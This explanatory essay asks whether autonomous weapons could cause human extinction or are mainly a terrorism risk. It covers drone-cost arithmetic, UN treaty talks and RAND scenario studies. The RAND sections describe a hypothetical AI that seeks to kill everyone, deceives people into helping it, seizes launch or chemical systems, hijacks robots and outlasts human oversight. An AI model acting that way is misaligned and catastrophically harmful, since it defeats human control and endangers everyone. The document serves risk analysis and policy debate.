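# Killer robots: whether human extinction is a credible outcome, compared with terrorism and other limited harms

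## The two claims and what each would require

"Killer robot" is the popular name for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. People have two different fears about such weapons. One is that they could cause human extinction. The other is that terrorists, and other groups too small to field an army, could obtain them and use them on crowds.

Both fears appeared together in February 2008, when Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave a keynote talk at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. His university announced the talk under the heading *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008). Neither Sharkey nor the university explained how humanity might die out. Sharkey's concrete warning was about terrorism. He thought that robots might soon replace suicide bombers, and that once armies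 had fielded the new weapons, others could copy them fairly easily. Parts were getting cheaper, and he put the cost of a small drone with satellite guidance and an autopilot at around £250.

A £250 drone is decent evidence that a small group could attack a crowd, but it provides no evidence about whether killer robots could cause human extinction. Much of the later argument over killer robots has the same gap between evidence of limited harm and claims about extinction.

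### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person switches it on. Israel's Harpy is a common example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensors pick up a radar signal that its software classes as hostile, then dives on the source and explodes. Nobody chooses which radar it hits. A remotely piloted drone, such as a small quadcopter carrying a grenade, is not autonomous in this sense because a soldier watches the picture from its camera, decides whom to attack and steers it.

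Many weapons fall between the two. Some drones have final-approach guidance, software that steers them over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Neither this nor flying a long way without a pilot is enough to make a drone autonomous. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and halved the country's crude output. Sharkey noted in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, published by Scientific American in 2020, that each drone had apparently flown to pre-programmed coordinates and that the drones did not communicate with one another. They were therefore not a swarm either, since the machines in a swarm coordinate. The £250 drone from his 2008 talk belongs in the same class, because satellite guidance takes it to a place but it cannot pick out a person there. It was his cheapest example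 of the terrorist danger, and it did not need the technology he was warning about.

Diplomats have spent years on the same boundary. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the United Nations expert group on these weapons provisionally defined them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. The group revised the wording in September 2026. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, its chair then said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular enemy formation chosen by the attackers from a class of targets from which the machine chooses, and said the second case stays within the definition.

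The definition does not require the weapon to be clever, or to use artificial intelligence at all. Read literally, it would include the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects warships from missiles. Sharkey excludes such guns because they are defensive, stay in one spot, do not target people and fire only after a human has switched them on in an emergency. He concedes in Scientific American that the distinction is a fine one. "Autonomous" describes who makes the last decision, so we can infer very little from it about how many people a weapon could kill.

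### The ladder of harm

A mass-casualty attack kills hundreds to tens of thousands of people in one place. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, three researchers on military AI, count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes at least one million deaths across several world regions within minutes to several years. Extinction means the death of every human, or of so many that the survivors cannot repopulate.

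These levels of harm are very far apart. A million deaths is a hundred times as many as ten thousand, and killing everyone would mean more than eight thousand times as many again. Extinction is also more than a larger catastrophe, because the last people are the hardest to kill. An attack that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave over 80 million people alive, probably in the places that were hardest for the weapons to reach. Showing that robots could kill a great many people is therefore only the first step in arguing that they could cause extinction.

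Some serious harms are larger than a single attack but smaller than a global event. A regional war can kill several hundred thousand people, and robots might make such wars more likely or larger. Someone can reasonably reject the extinction claim and still think such wars are the main reason to worry about killer robots.

### Two routes to extinction

In one route to extinction, people build and launch the machines, though not necessarily wanting that result. Sharkey's article for Scientific American imagines the year 2040, with thousands of autonomous tanks along Russia's border with Europe. A sensor fault leads one tank to shoot down an airliner. NATO's machines respond in less than ten seconds, and jamming cuts commanders off from their own weapons. Twenty-two minutes after the first shot, the tanks are closing on Helsinki, Kyiv and Tbilisi while leaders consider their nuclear arsenals.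 The story ends there, but if it went on to a global catastrophe, nuclear weapons would presumably cause most of the deaths. The scenario is therefore an argument that robots could start a nuclear war, and whether anyone would survive that war depends on the effects of nuclear weapons.

In the other route, an AI system turns robots against people. This presupposes loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon is a much smaller problem. A Harpy that dives on the wrong radar fails once, in one place, and has no longer-term aim. An AI that turned robots against people would have to pursue an aim over a long period against people trying to defeat it. It would also have to command large numbers of robots, by seizing them, building them or getting people to build them.

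The requirements look like this next to those of a terrorist attack:

| | People use robots to kill everyone | An AI system uses robots to kill everyone | Terrorists attack with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Somebody wants all people dead, themselves included, or a war runs far beyond anyone's aims | The system has a goal that living humans obstruct, and nobody can switch it off | A group is willing to kill strangers |
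| Numbers | Enough machines for over eight billion people, unless other weapons do most of the work | The same, from factories the system controls or deceives people into running | One machine may do; a few dozen would be a large attack |
| Reach | Every continent, and also ships, mines, bunkers and remote islands | The same | One street, stadium or convoy |
| Endurance | Months or years of searching, while the crews who recharge and repair the machines are themselves among the victims | The same, and afterwards power, mining and manufacture without human workers, if the system is to last | Minutes |
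| Countermeasures | The machines keep beating every defender, while the defenders learn | The same, and the system also survives attempts to cut its power and networks | The attackers get past the guards once |

Extinction requires every condition in the table to be met, because if any one fails, somebody survives. A terrorist group can fail repeatedly and still cause harm if one attack succeeds.

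The two extinction columns have different weak points. On the human route, motive looks weakest, because states fight to gain something and terrorists usually want an audience, so both need survivors. An AI system might not need survivors, but this route assumes a machine with a hostile goal and the ability to defeat all human resistance. Endurance is also harder on this route, because the mechanics and miners would be dead. To outlast humanity, the system would need general-purpose robots that could do most manual work in places built for people, including repairing robots and building more of them.

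An AI might not need robots to do the killing, however. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined nerve gas and tiny target-seeking robots appearing all over the globe, and added that a superintelligent machine could probably devise something more effective. An AI that killed by engineered disease would need robots mainly for the work afterwards, such as mending power lines. If that is right, the performance of today's armed drones is far more relevant to killing by robot than to killing by disease, where robots' ability to do maintenance matters more.

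### From the 2015 letter to the Geneva talks

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that thousands of AI and robotics researchers later signed. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They feared an arms race that would make these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they would be cheap, easy to mass-produce and soon on the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them. They did not predict human extinction. The institute makes much the same case today on its page *Slaughterbots are here*.

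That name comes from a short film that the institute released in November 2017 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It opens with an executive onstage presenting a drone that fits in his palm. The drone finds a face, flies at the forehead and fires a small explosive charge. He boasts that one large order could kill half a city, "the bad half". In the news reports that follow, drones have killed senators, all from one party, and then students who had shared a political video. Nobody knows who sent them. Russell closes the film by telling viewers that the technology already exists in separate pieces. Experts have disputed ever since whether such an attack would work. But the executive is selling the power to kill some people and spare the rest, which a buyer who wanted everybody dead would not need.

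Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Their review conference in December 2021 ended without treaty negotiations, as Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). In September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a report containing elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the United States and Russia had first weakened the report, with references to predictability and reliability among the parts removed.

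The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Member states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, and the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. In Geneva, around 100 states supported the move towards regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. For now, the existing laws of war apply, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

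States have been negotiating rules like those in the expert group's draft of December 2025. Under the draft, users would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system may carry out on its own. They would be able to deactivate it in time and would prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. These limits affect how far an attack can spread and whether a crew keeps control of its weapon. They would do little about an AI system that had already escaped control. Terrorists would ignore them, but a treaty might still reduce the supply of weapons. Anews reported that the UN human rights office expects armed groups and criminals to gain easier access to weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

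### Who fears what

Most campaigners for a treaty reject the Hollywood version of killer robots. Sharkey wrote in Scientific American that autonomous weapons are tanks, planes, ships and submarines under computer control, "not self-aware, humanoid 'Terminator' robots". Amandeep Gill, who chaired the UN talks in 2017, similarly said, "The robots are not taking over the world," as Williams reported in *UN Autonomous Weapons Chief Declares Killer Skynet Robots Won't Rule Over Humans*.

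Campaigners sometimes use stronger language. Before the November conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of "existential dangers" in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The harms her organisation and its partners listed there were unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. These harms are grave but fall short of extinction, so "existential" is better read here as emphasis than as a forecast.

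Russell fears mass killing. A remotely piloted drone needs an operator, so an attacker with a thousand drones must find a thousand pilots or fly the drones in turns. Autonomy removes that limit, so a few people could launch as many weapons as they could pay for. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, fear a system that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human survival, and the kind of weapon it might use matters little to their argument.

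The Future of Life Institute has told readers of its popular introduction to AI risk that the main concern is misaligned intelligence, which needs only an internet connection and no body. Some people who work on extinction risk conclude that killer robots are a distraction, and that effort spent on drones is taken from the larger danger. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, answered them in 2020, though he remarked that he had not seen their argument set out in writing in any detail. He replied that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction and could make war between great powers more likely, and that controlling them would be practice for controlling more advanced AI. Campaigners have the opposite complaint. The Future of Life Institute objects that talk of the Terminator leads people to assume that autonomous weapons belong to the far future, when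 armies already have them.

The camps overlap despite their quarrel. Russell made the film and has also written a book about losing control of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, another founder of the institute, campaigns on both issues. After the November conference, he complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for talking about the weapons "for the 14th year". If Aguirre is right that this is practice for governing more powerful systems, the slow progress is a bad sign for that later effort.

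## Calculations: how many people drones could kill

The number of people an attacker could kill with drones depends on how many drones the attacker launches, how often they succeed and how many people each one kills. Published estimates mostly come down to two lines of arithmetic:

*Drones needed = people targeted ÷ (success rate × deaths per successful drone)*

*Cost = drones needed × price of one drone × delivery factor*

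"People targeted" means everyone the attacker wants dead. The success rate is the share of launched drones that kill somebody. A drone can fail because it breaks down, loses its way, hits a net, reaches an empty street or wounds people without killing them. Deaths per successful drone is one for a slaughterbot, the palm-sized machine in the 2017 film, since it destroys itself when it kills its victim. A heavier bomb would raise that figure but would need a larger and more expensive drone, and Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out in a 2022 chapter on military AI that the supply of bombs would then become the limit. The delivery factor covers the cost of getting the drones close enough to use. A factor of two means the attacker spends as much on delivery as on the drones.

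### From one city to everyone

Aguirre, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), estimated the size and cost of a slaughterbot attack on a city. He thought that mass production could soon bring the price of a slaughterbot down to $100. He assumed that half of the drones would kill one person each, and he doubled the cost to allow for delivery. Each death would therefore take two drones and cost $400, made up of $200 for hardware and $200 for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

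The executive in the film says that killing half a city would cost $25 million, as Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, recalls in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. At $400 a death, that would be enough to kill 62,500 people, half the population of a fairly small city.

The same formula gives a figure for killing a million people, or all 8.2 billion. The table starts with Aguirre's assumptions, then assumes that only one drone in ten succeeds. The last column uses 2026 prices. Felix Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, estimates that a small attack drone and a module to guide its final approach cost about $500 each. He also reports that 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets. A success rate of 25 per cent is therefore generous, since a drone can reach its target and still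 kill nobody. Every column keeps Aguirre's doubling for delivery and his assumption that each successful drone kills one person.

| People killed | $100 a drone, half succeed | $100 a drone, one in ten succeeds | $1,000 a drone, one in four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 drones, $40 million | 1 million drones, $200 million | 400,000 drones, $800 million |
| 1 million | 2 million drones, $400 million | 10 million drones, $2 billion | 4 million drones, $8 billion |
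| 8.2 billion | 16.4 billion drones, $3.3 trillion | 82 billion drones, $16.4 trillion | 33 billion drones, $66 trillion |

A medium-sized state could afford any of the sums in the top row. At $400 to $8,000 per death, an attack that killed a hundred people would cost $40,000 to $800,000. Many armed groups could afford that, so lack of money is a poor reason to dismiss the terrorism claim.

Killing everyone (the bottom row), however, would cost more than a year of world military spending, even on Aguirre's figures. Governments together spend a little under $3 trillion a year on their armed forces, and that total includes the budgets of all the armies that would be defending the victims. With one success in ten, the cost rises to about six years of world military spending. At 2026 prices, it is more than twenty years.

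The formula also uses averages, which are a poor guide to extinction. Suppose an attacker sent two drones after every person alive, and each drone had a 50% chance of killing its target. One person in four would survive both, leaving more than two billion people alive. To reduce the expected number of survivors to one, the attacker would need 33 drones per person, or about 270 billion in all. Fewer would be enough if the swarm sent spare drones after survivors, but that would require information on who was still alive, and where, across the whole world.

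### How far to trust the city estimate

Aguirre gives no evidence for his 50 per cent, and a reader who had argued the sceptical side before disputed the scenario in the discussion below his essay. The reader said that the cheapest micro-drones have a range of around 100 metres, while consumer drones that can fly between one and eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. Drones flying at 20 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away, and the noise and phone alerts would have warned them by then. Most people are also inside a building or vehicle at any given time. The reader expected the attack to end within minutes, as the batteries ran out, and doubted that any group other than a state could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines.

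Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative. He thought the reader had assumed that attackers would make little progress while defenders protected every soft target. He agreed that small states that make or buy the weapons are a far greater risk than a rogue terrorist organisation for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, but warned that weapons can pass from states to such groups.

I think the reader is more convincing than Aguirre about range and shelter, because walls and limited battery life protect people without any advance preparation. Aguirre is more convincing about nets and interceptors, which most towns do not have.

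Choussat agrees with Aguirre that massacring civilians is technically easier than fighting a war. On a battlefield, a drone must tell friend from foe and see through decoys and camouflage. An attacker willing to kill anyone can do without most of that. Choussat also says that drones can already navigate inside buildings, though these typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. He expects disposable versions to need far less equipment. If they did not, and each cost $20,000, the cost of killing 100,000 people at a 25 per cent success rate would rise to $16 billion. His article is a warning and contains no estimate of deaths, so it is better evidence that such an attack is becoming feasible than for any particular death toll.

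### Weapons of mass destruction, with a ceiling

Aguirre calls anti-personnel drones of this kind weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person kill many with very little support. With guns, tanks and ordinary aircraft, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, so a massacre takes an army or something like one. A drone that kills only one person can meet Aguirre's definition if somebody can launch 100,000 of them at once.

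In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) reached the same label by different reasoning. He suggested that governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from other arms because of the scale of the killing, the near impossibility of sparing civilians, and unusual ways of causing harm such as disease and radiation. Swarms can kill on a large scale because an attacker can keep adding drones, but they do it with ordinary bombs and bullets. The risk to civilians depends on who picks the targets. A swarm under human control is no worse at sparing civilians than other long-range weapons, but the software of a fully autonomous one has to tell a rifle from a rake, and a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with one. Kallenborn thought software would not be able to do this in the near future. He therefore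 counted only armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

If software improved enough for a swarm to pick out soldiers without error, the swarm would no longer meet Kallenborn's definition but would still meet Aguirre's. Aguirre even regards precision as a danger, because people unwilling to kill everyone in a city might be willing to kill only the residents they hate.

In the Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn says that swarms can exceed any arbitrary threshold for mass casualties, but the upper limit he gives elsewhere is far below a global catastrophe. In a later article, he wrote that swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he put at "tens-of-thousands of deaths", and were unlikely to match most other major nuclear weapons. The notice for one of his talks, START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, likens swarms to chemical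 weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons. This comparison leaves out contagious weapons, which can spread from their first victims to people the attacker never reached. With drones, every further death takes at least one more drone unless each carries a bigger weapon.

Defences are a major reason for caution. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones, and adds that nets and small arms may stop some swarms. He also describes a computer model in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four got through. That happens to match Aguirre's 50 per cent, but jamming equipment already available would have significantly reduced the number of hits. Kallenborn rates swarms a poor strategic deterrent because a state needs a deterrent it can count on, and a target might defend itself against a swarm.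 He still thinks swarms could be highly effective against crowds and infantry, who have little protection.

### Turchin's sum for the whole world

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin, who writes about extinction risks, first calculated the cost of killing everyone under assumptions that deliberately favored the attacker. Small camera drones sold for $30, and he supposed that each one could become a perfect killer and reach its victim at no extra cost. He rounded the population up to ten billion, so the total came to $300 billion. He considered this out of reach even for a superpower, which he estimated elsewhere in the manuscript would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon.

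His estimate of $30 a death is far below Aguirre's $400, partly because he assumes a cheaper drone but more because he leaves out the costs of failed drones and delivery. Applying Aguirre's success rate and doubling the cost for delivery, as Aguirre does, brings a $30 drone to $120 a death and the total to $1.2 trillion.

Turchin knew that the easy case was unrealistic. Small drones' batteries lasted about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres, so the drones would need carriers. He expected the carriers to cost more than the drones, which alone would raise the delivery factor above two. A billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which he thought only large cargo ships could carry. At that weight, two drones for everyone now alive would weigh more than 1.6 million tonnes.

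He then asked what another ten years of progress might change. Small fuel engines could perhaps extend the range to 1,000 kilometres, though he accepted that this would still not cover the Earth. Drones that recharged from sunlight would spend most of their time resting and could not cross oceans. He expected much more progress on price. Using a standard manufacturing rule that unit costs fall as output grows, he calculated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the price of each to a seventh, from a bulk price of just under $10 to about $1.30. Tens of billions of drones would then cost around $100 billion, within his limit for a superpower.

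Eight years later, Turchin's forecast looks inaccurate. He started from the price of a toy, but the drones Choussat describes cost about $500 and usually fly for 15 minutes. They are bigger than the machines Turchin had in mind, so the comparison is rough, but they are what armies buy when they want a cheap drone that kills. Turchin also relied on a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. That projection looks far too high, since Maas and his co-authors cite an estimate of around 5 million for 2020.

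Shelter could also increase the number of drones needed. Turchin argued that it would save very few people, because a family cannot stay in a basement for more than a few days and only a few thousand people have access to really good protection. He thought that killing one person in a bunker, a warship or a well-defended military unit might take hundreds of drones. With only a few million people in such places, he estimated that this would require about a billion more drones, a small addition to the total. This estimate depends heavily on how many people are hard to reach. If they made up 1 per cent of humanity, or 82 million people, and each took 300 drones to kill, the attacker would need almost 25 billion drones for them, compared with about 16 billion for everybody else on Aguirre's assumptions.

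Turchin's list of defences against drones includes nuclear submarines, which can stay away from the surface for six months or more, and remote islands that drones may be unable to reach. He wrote that only a few people would survive in these places and that they "would have to create civilization from scratch". If they succeeded, the attack would have been a global catastrophe but not human extinction.

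He also turned the usual objections into conditions that would have to hold before drone swarms became a global risk:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after engineers have shrunk the software of a self-driving car to fit a drone. Otherwise the greater danger comes first.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of carriers.
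- They can get through defences and outnumber the targets that have protection.
- Somebody builds an enormous drone army and it attacks civilians, whether through a world war, a cyberattack or a mistaken command.

Turchin's most interesting idea, in the last condition, is that nobody needs to want human extinction if a state already owns a drone army large enough to cause it. An accident or a hacker could then trigger the killing. He wrote out the order as a program of a few lines that finds a human, kills the human and repeats. This weakens the objection that no sane government would choose such a war, but a state would first have to build billions of anti-personnel drones for some other reason.

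Turchin put the probability of extinction by drone swarm at 1 per cent. He gave no period for the estimate and did not derive it from his five conditions. If the conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 40 per cent for the product to be 1 per cent. At 20 per cent each, the product would be about 0.03 per cent. The conditions are not really independent, since an arms race would make drones cheaper as well as more numerous, but the calculation shows how much the estimate could overestimate drones. It is better to treat the 1 per cent figure as a guess. Turchin concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to end humanity and were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war.

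In his manuscript, Turchin also credits Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, with the idea that 50 billion microscopic drones, each weighing 200 micrograms, could carry enough poison to kill humanity and would fit in a suitcase. That many drones would weigh 10 tonnes, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Turchin dates the source to 2006, but *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) contains no such calculation. It discusses machines that copy themselves and argues that a ban on the underlying research would do more harm than good. It refers readers to other works on weapons, so the claim may come from one of those or from another text by Freitas. The claim should not count as evidence until someone traces its source.

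### Factories and rival weapons

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubted that drone swarms would soon reach even their threshold for a global catastrophe. They thought the world made too few drones, nobody had worked out how to deliver them, and states already had other weapons for the purpose.

The production figures Maas and colleagues used are out of date. They cited a 2019 estimate by Jane's, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine and Russia now build millions of small attack drones a year, and Choussat attributes 80 per cent of the casualties in their war to drone strikes. Even at the time, Maas and colleagues acknowledged that civilian factories could raise output. On Aguirre's assumptions, the 5 million consumer drones sold in 2020 could have killed 2.5 million people if they had all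 been weapons. I would therefore drop the argument that too few drones are made to kill a million people.

Drone production falls far short of what extinction would require. At 5 million drones a year, making 16.4 billion would take more than 3,000 years. Even at a hundred times that rate, it would take 33 years, so the oldest batteries would die long before the last drones were built, and other governments would have three decades to notice. The gap would narrow if states built factories on a wartime scale. Maas and colleagues note that US Navy discussions in 2020 already considered "super swarms" of up to a million drones, but extinction would require more than 16,000 times that many.

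The comparison with other weapons matters most for states that already own them. The chapter prices an American B61 nuclear bomb at $4.9 million and a North Korean warhead at between $18 million and $53 million. Aguirre's $40 million attack falls within the North Korean range, so Maas and colleagues judged drones somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. At 2026 prices the comparison is much worse for drones, because $800 million would buy at least fifteen North Korean warheads. As Aguirre points out, the warhead prices leave out the billions that a country must first spend to develop nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons might still choose drones, which can be made without uranium or plutonium.

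Choussat expects such states to want drone swarms. He argues that a swarm would make a more usable threat than a biological weapon because its effects could remain within one city, while a disease could spread back to the country that released it. This is a good reason to worry about drone attacks on cities, but also a reason to doubt that drones would cause extinction, since governments would want them because the killing could be limited.

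### Which terms fail first

Neither money nor factory output is much of an obstacle to a state attacking a single city. The success rate is uncertain because it depends on how many people are outdoors, how quickly they hear a warning and what defences the city has. At a 1 per cent success rate, killing 100,000 people would take 10 million drones, and the seemingly cheap weapon would start to look impractical.

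Delivering the drones becomes a serious problem at a million deaths, at least if the deaths must be spread across several regions to count as a global catastrophe. The attacker would have to strike several distant cities almost simultaneously, because any delay would give the later ones time to close their airspace and send people indoors. A state at war might manage this, but it would probably have missiles and bombers that could do more damage.

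An attack meant to kill everyone would fail first at delivering the drones. A dense city can have more than 10,000 people per square kilometre, while the average for all land outside Antarctica is about 60. A carrier releasing drones with a two-kilometre range would therefore have far fewer people within reach on average than in a dense city, and covering all of that land would take more than ten million release points. Aguirre's factor of two makes sense for a crowded place near a port or a road, but not for herders, fishing crews and mountain villages.

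The assumed success rate would stop holding soon afterwards, because the people still alive after the first weeks would be those with the best shelter, the most warning and the strongest reason to shoot at any drone they heard. Factory output is the next obstacle, with a shortfall equal to decades or centuries of production, and money is probably the last. A reply in the discussion under Aguirre's essay, apparently his own, comes close to the same conclusion, saying that in the medium term, weapons that cannot reproduce themselves would threaten the world mainly by setting off a nuclear war.

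An AI system that controlled its own mines and factories could ignore the prices in these estimates because it would have nobody to pay. It would still have the same problems delivering the drones and finding people who had hidden.

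## Scenario studies: an AI system that commands robots

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. The study considers robots mainly as labour. An AI system that owned mines and factories would still need something to dig the ore, drive the trucks and mend the machines. People do nearly all of that work today.

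### RAND's three cases

The three researchers began as sceptics. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer set out their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered. One good counterexample would refute this, but the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario could be quite plausible without being conclusive.

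Vermeer and his colleagues assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed. Vermeer says they doubted that forecasts of AI extinction were much use for making policy, and leaving motive out let them work on questions with firmer answers, such as how much farmland nuclear fallout could cover. They counted the AI's attempt as a failure if civilisation collapsed but some people survived.

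Nuclear war did not meet that standard. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways the team thought AI might start one: a government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could break into the control systems. Vermeer then assumes the AI has all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. That is still too few to hit everybody or contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. On this evidence, Sharkey's imagined tank war would probably leave survivors even if it turned nuclear.

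The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now, so an event smaller than the worst of them could still be extremely dangerous. The finding also depends on today's arsenals. In a panel discussion covered by The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agreed that existing weapons could probably not cause extinction, but he thought a country that really wanted to could build an arsenal that plausibly would.

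The team took engineered disease more seriously. Vermeer's survival arithmetic is easiest to follow as a formula:

*Survivors = population × (share never infected + share infected × share of the infected who recover)*

If a disease infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, 820,000 would survive, which matches Vermeer's figure of "more than 800,000". He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease that infected everyone would have to kill 99.99994 per cent of them. The share of people never infected matters even more. If one person in a thousand escaped infection, 8.2 million would survive even if the disease killed everyone it infected.

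RAND judged that designers could probably get lethality close to 100 per cent with a combination of pathogens, so the main difficulty is infecting everyone. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them by some other means. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

The 820,000 survivors would be in a worse position than their number suggests. If one person in ten thousand survived, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors, many too old to have children. Only an urban area of about 30 million would have the few thousand that Vermeer thinks sufficient. In a passage of the RAND report that The Sociable quotes, the researchers warn that extinction could remain a high risk even with a viable population, because so few people would be far more vulnerable to the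 next natural disaster. They also warn that an attacker might combine methods, by releasing a disease and then launching nuclear strikes on the places where people had survived. The survival figures are a good reason to doubt that a single attack would cause extinction, but they do not show that the survivors would recover.

The last case, climate change, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute. AI's role was less obvious here than in any of the other cases.

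In his summary for the public, Vermeer says it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone. He also says that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. RAND did not examine Turchin's idea, in which a mistaken command sets off a huge drone army, so the conclusion about accidents does not cover it.

### Robots as workers

The researchers found four things that an AI would need in all three cases:

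- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that do the harm, such as launch equipment or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one of these conditions were missing. In RAND's pathogen case, drones are a possible way to spread disease, and robots of some kind might hunt for survivors. But before an attack, the AI could use people for almost any physical task. The report says the AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics", and a technician who believes he works for an ordinary company can do a great deal of harm without knowing it. After the attack there would be no technicians, so the fourth condition is much harder to meet without robots.

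RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. A data centre draws its power from a grid that crews watch around the clock, and its emergency generators usually have fuel for a few days. Solar panels and batteries could run unattended for years, but the computers they supplied would break down one after another. Replacing a computer chip takes mines, chemical works and some of the world's most complicated factories, along with people to repair their equipment.

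RAND argues that this condition applies even to an AI with no interest in its own future. Such an AI could not just release its weapon and let the power fail, because the first attack would leave survivors and it would have to keep operating long enough to find them. That is a smaller task than running an industrial economy forever. A stockpile of spare computers, stored fuel and a modest number of repair robots might be enough for several years of searching.

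No firm figure exists for how many robots an AI would need to outlast humanity, but a rough estimate is possible. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and much of their work is feeding, teaching and treating other people or selling them things, which would no longer be necessary. If one job in a hundred remained essential, the AI would need about 36 million general-purpose robots. Killing everybody would take 16.4 billion slaughterbots on Aguirre's assumptions, which is several hundred times as many machines, but the general-purpose robots would be vastly more complicated. They would also have to do every kind of essential work, because a power station would eventually stop running if they could do only 95 per cent of its repairs.

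The AI might not have to build this workforce, because businesses and households could buy the robots first. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published four months after the extinction study. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, controlling robots that move freely and have dexterous hands. A hacker or a rogue AI that found a flaw common to many robots could send them all the same malicious instructions, so a single software update might put millions of them under an enemy's control.

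The main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks, while others block the roads and railways that emergency crews would use. About a million people live or work within reach of the fires and chemicals, and a third of American container shipping is disrupted. There might then be too few people to make repairs, because robots had been doing that work for years. This is directly relevant to the extinction study because, as robots take over maintenance, people depend more on them and an AI depends less on people.

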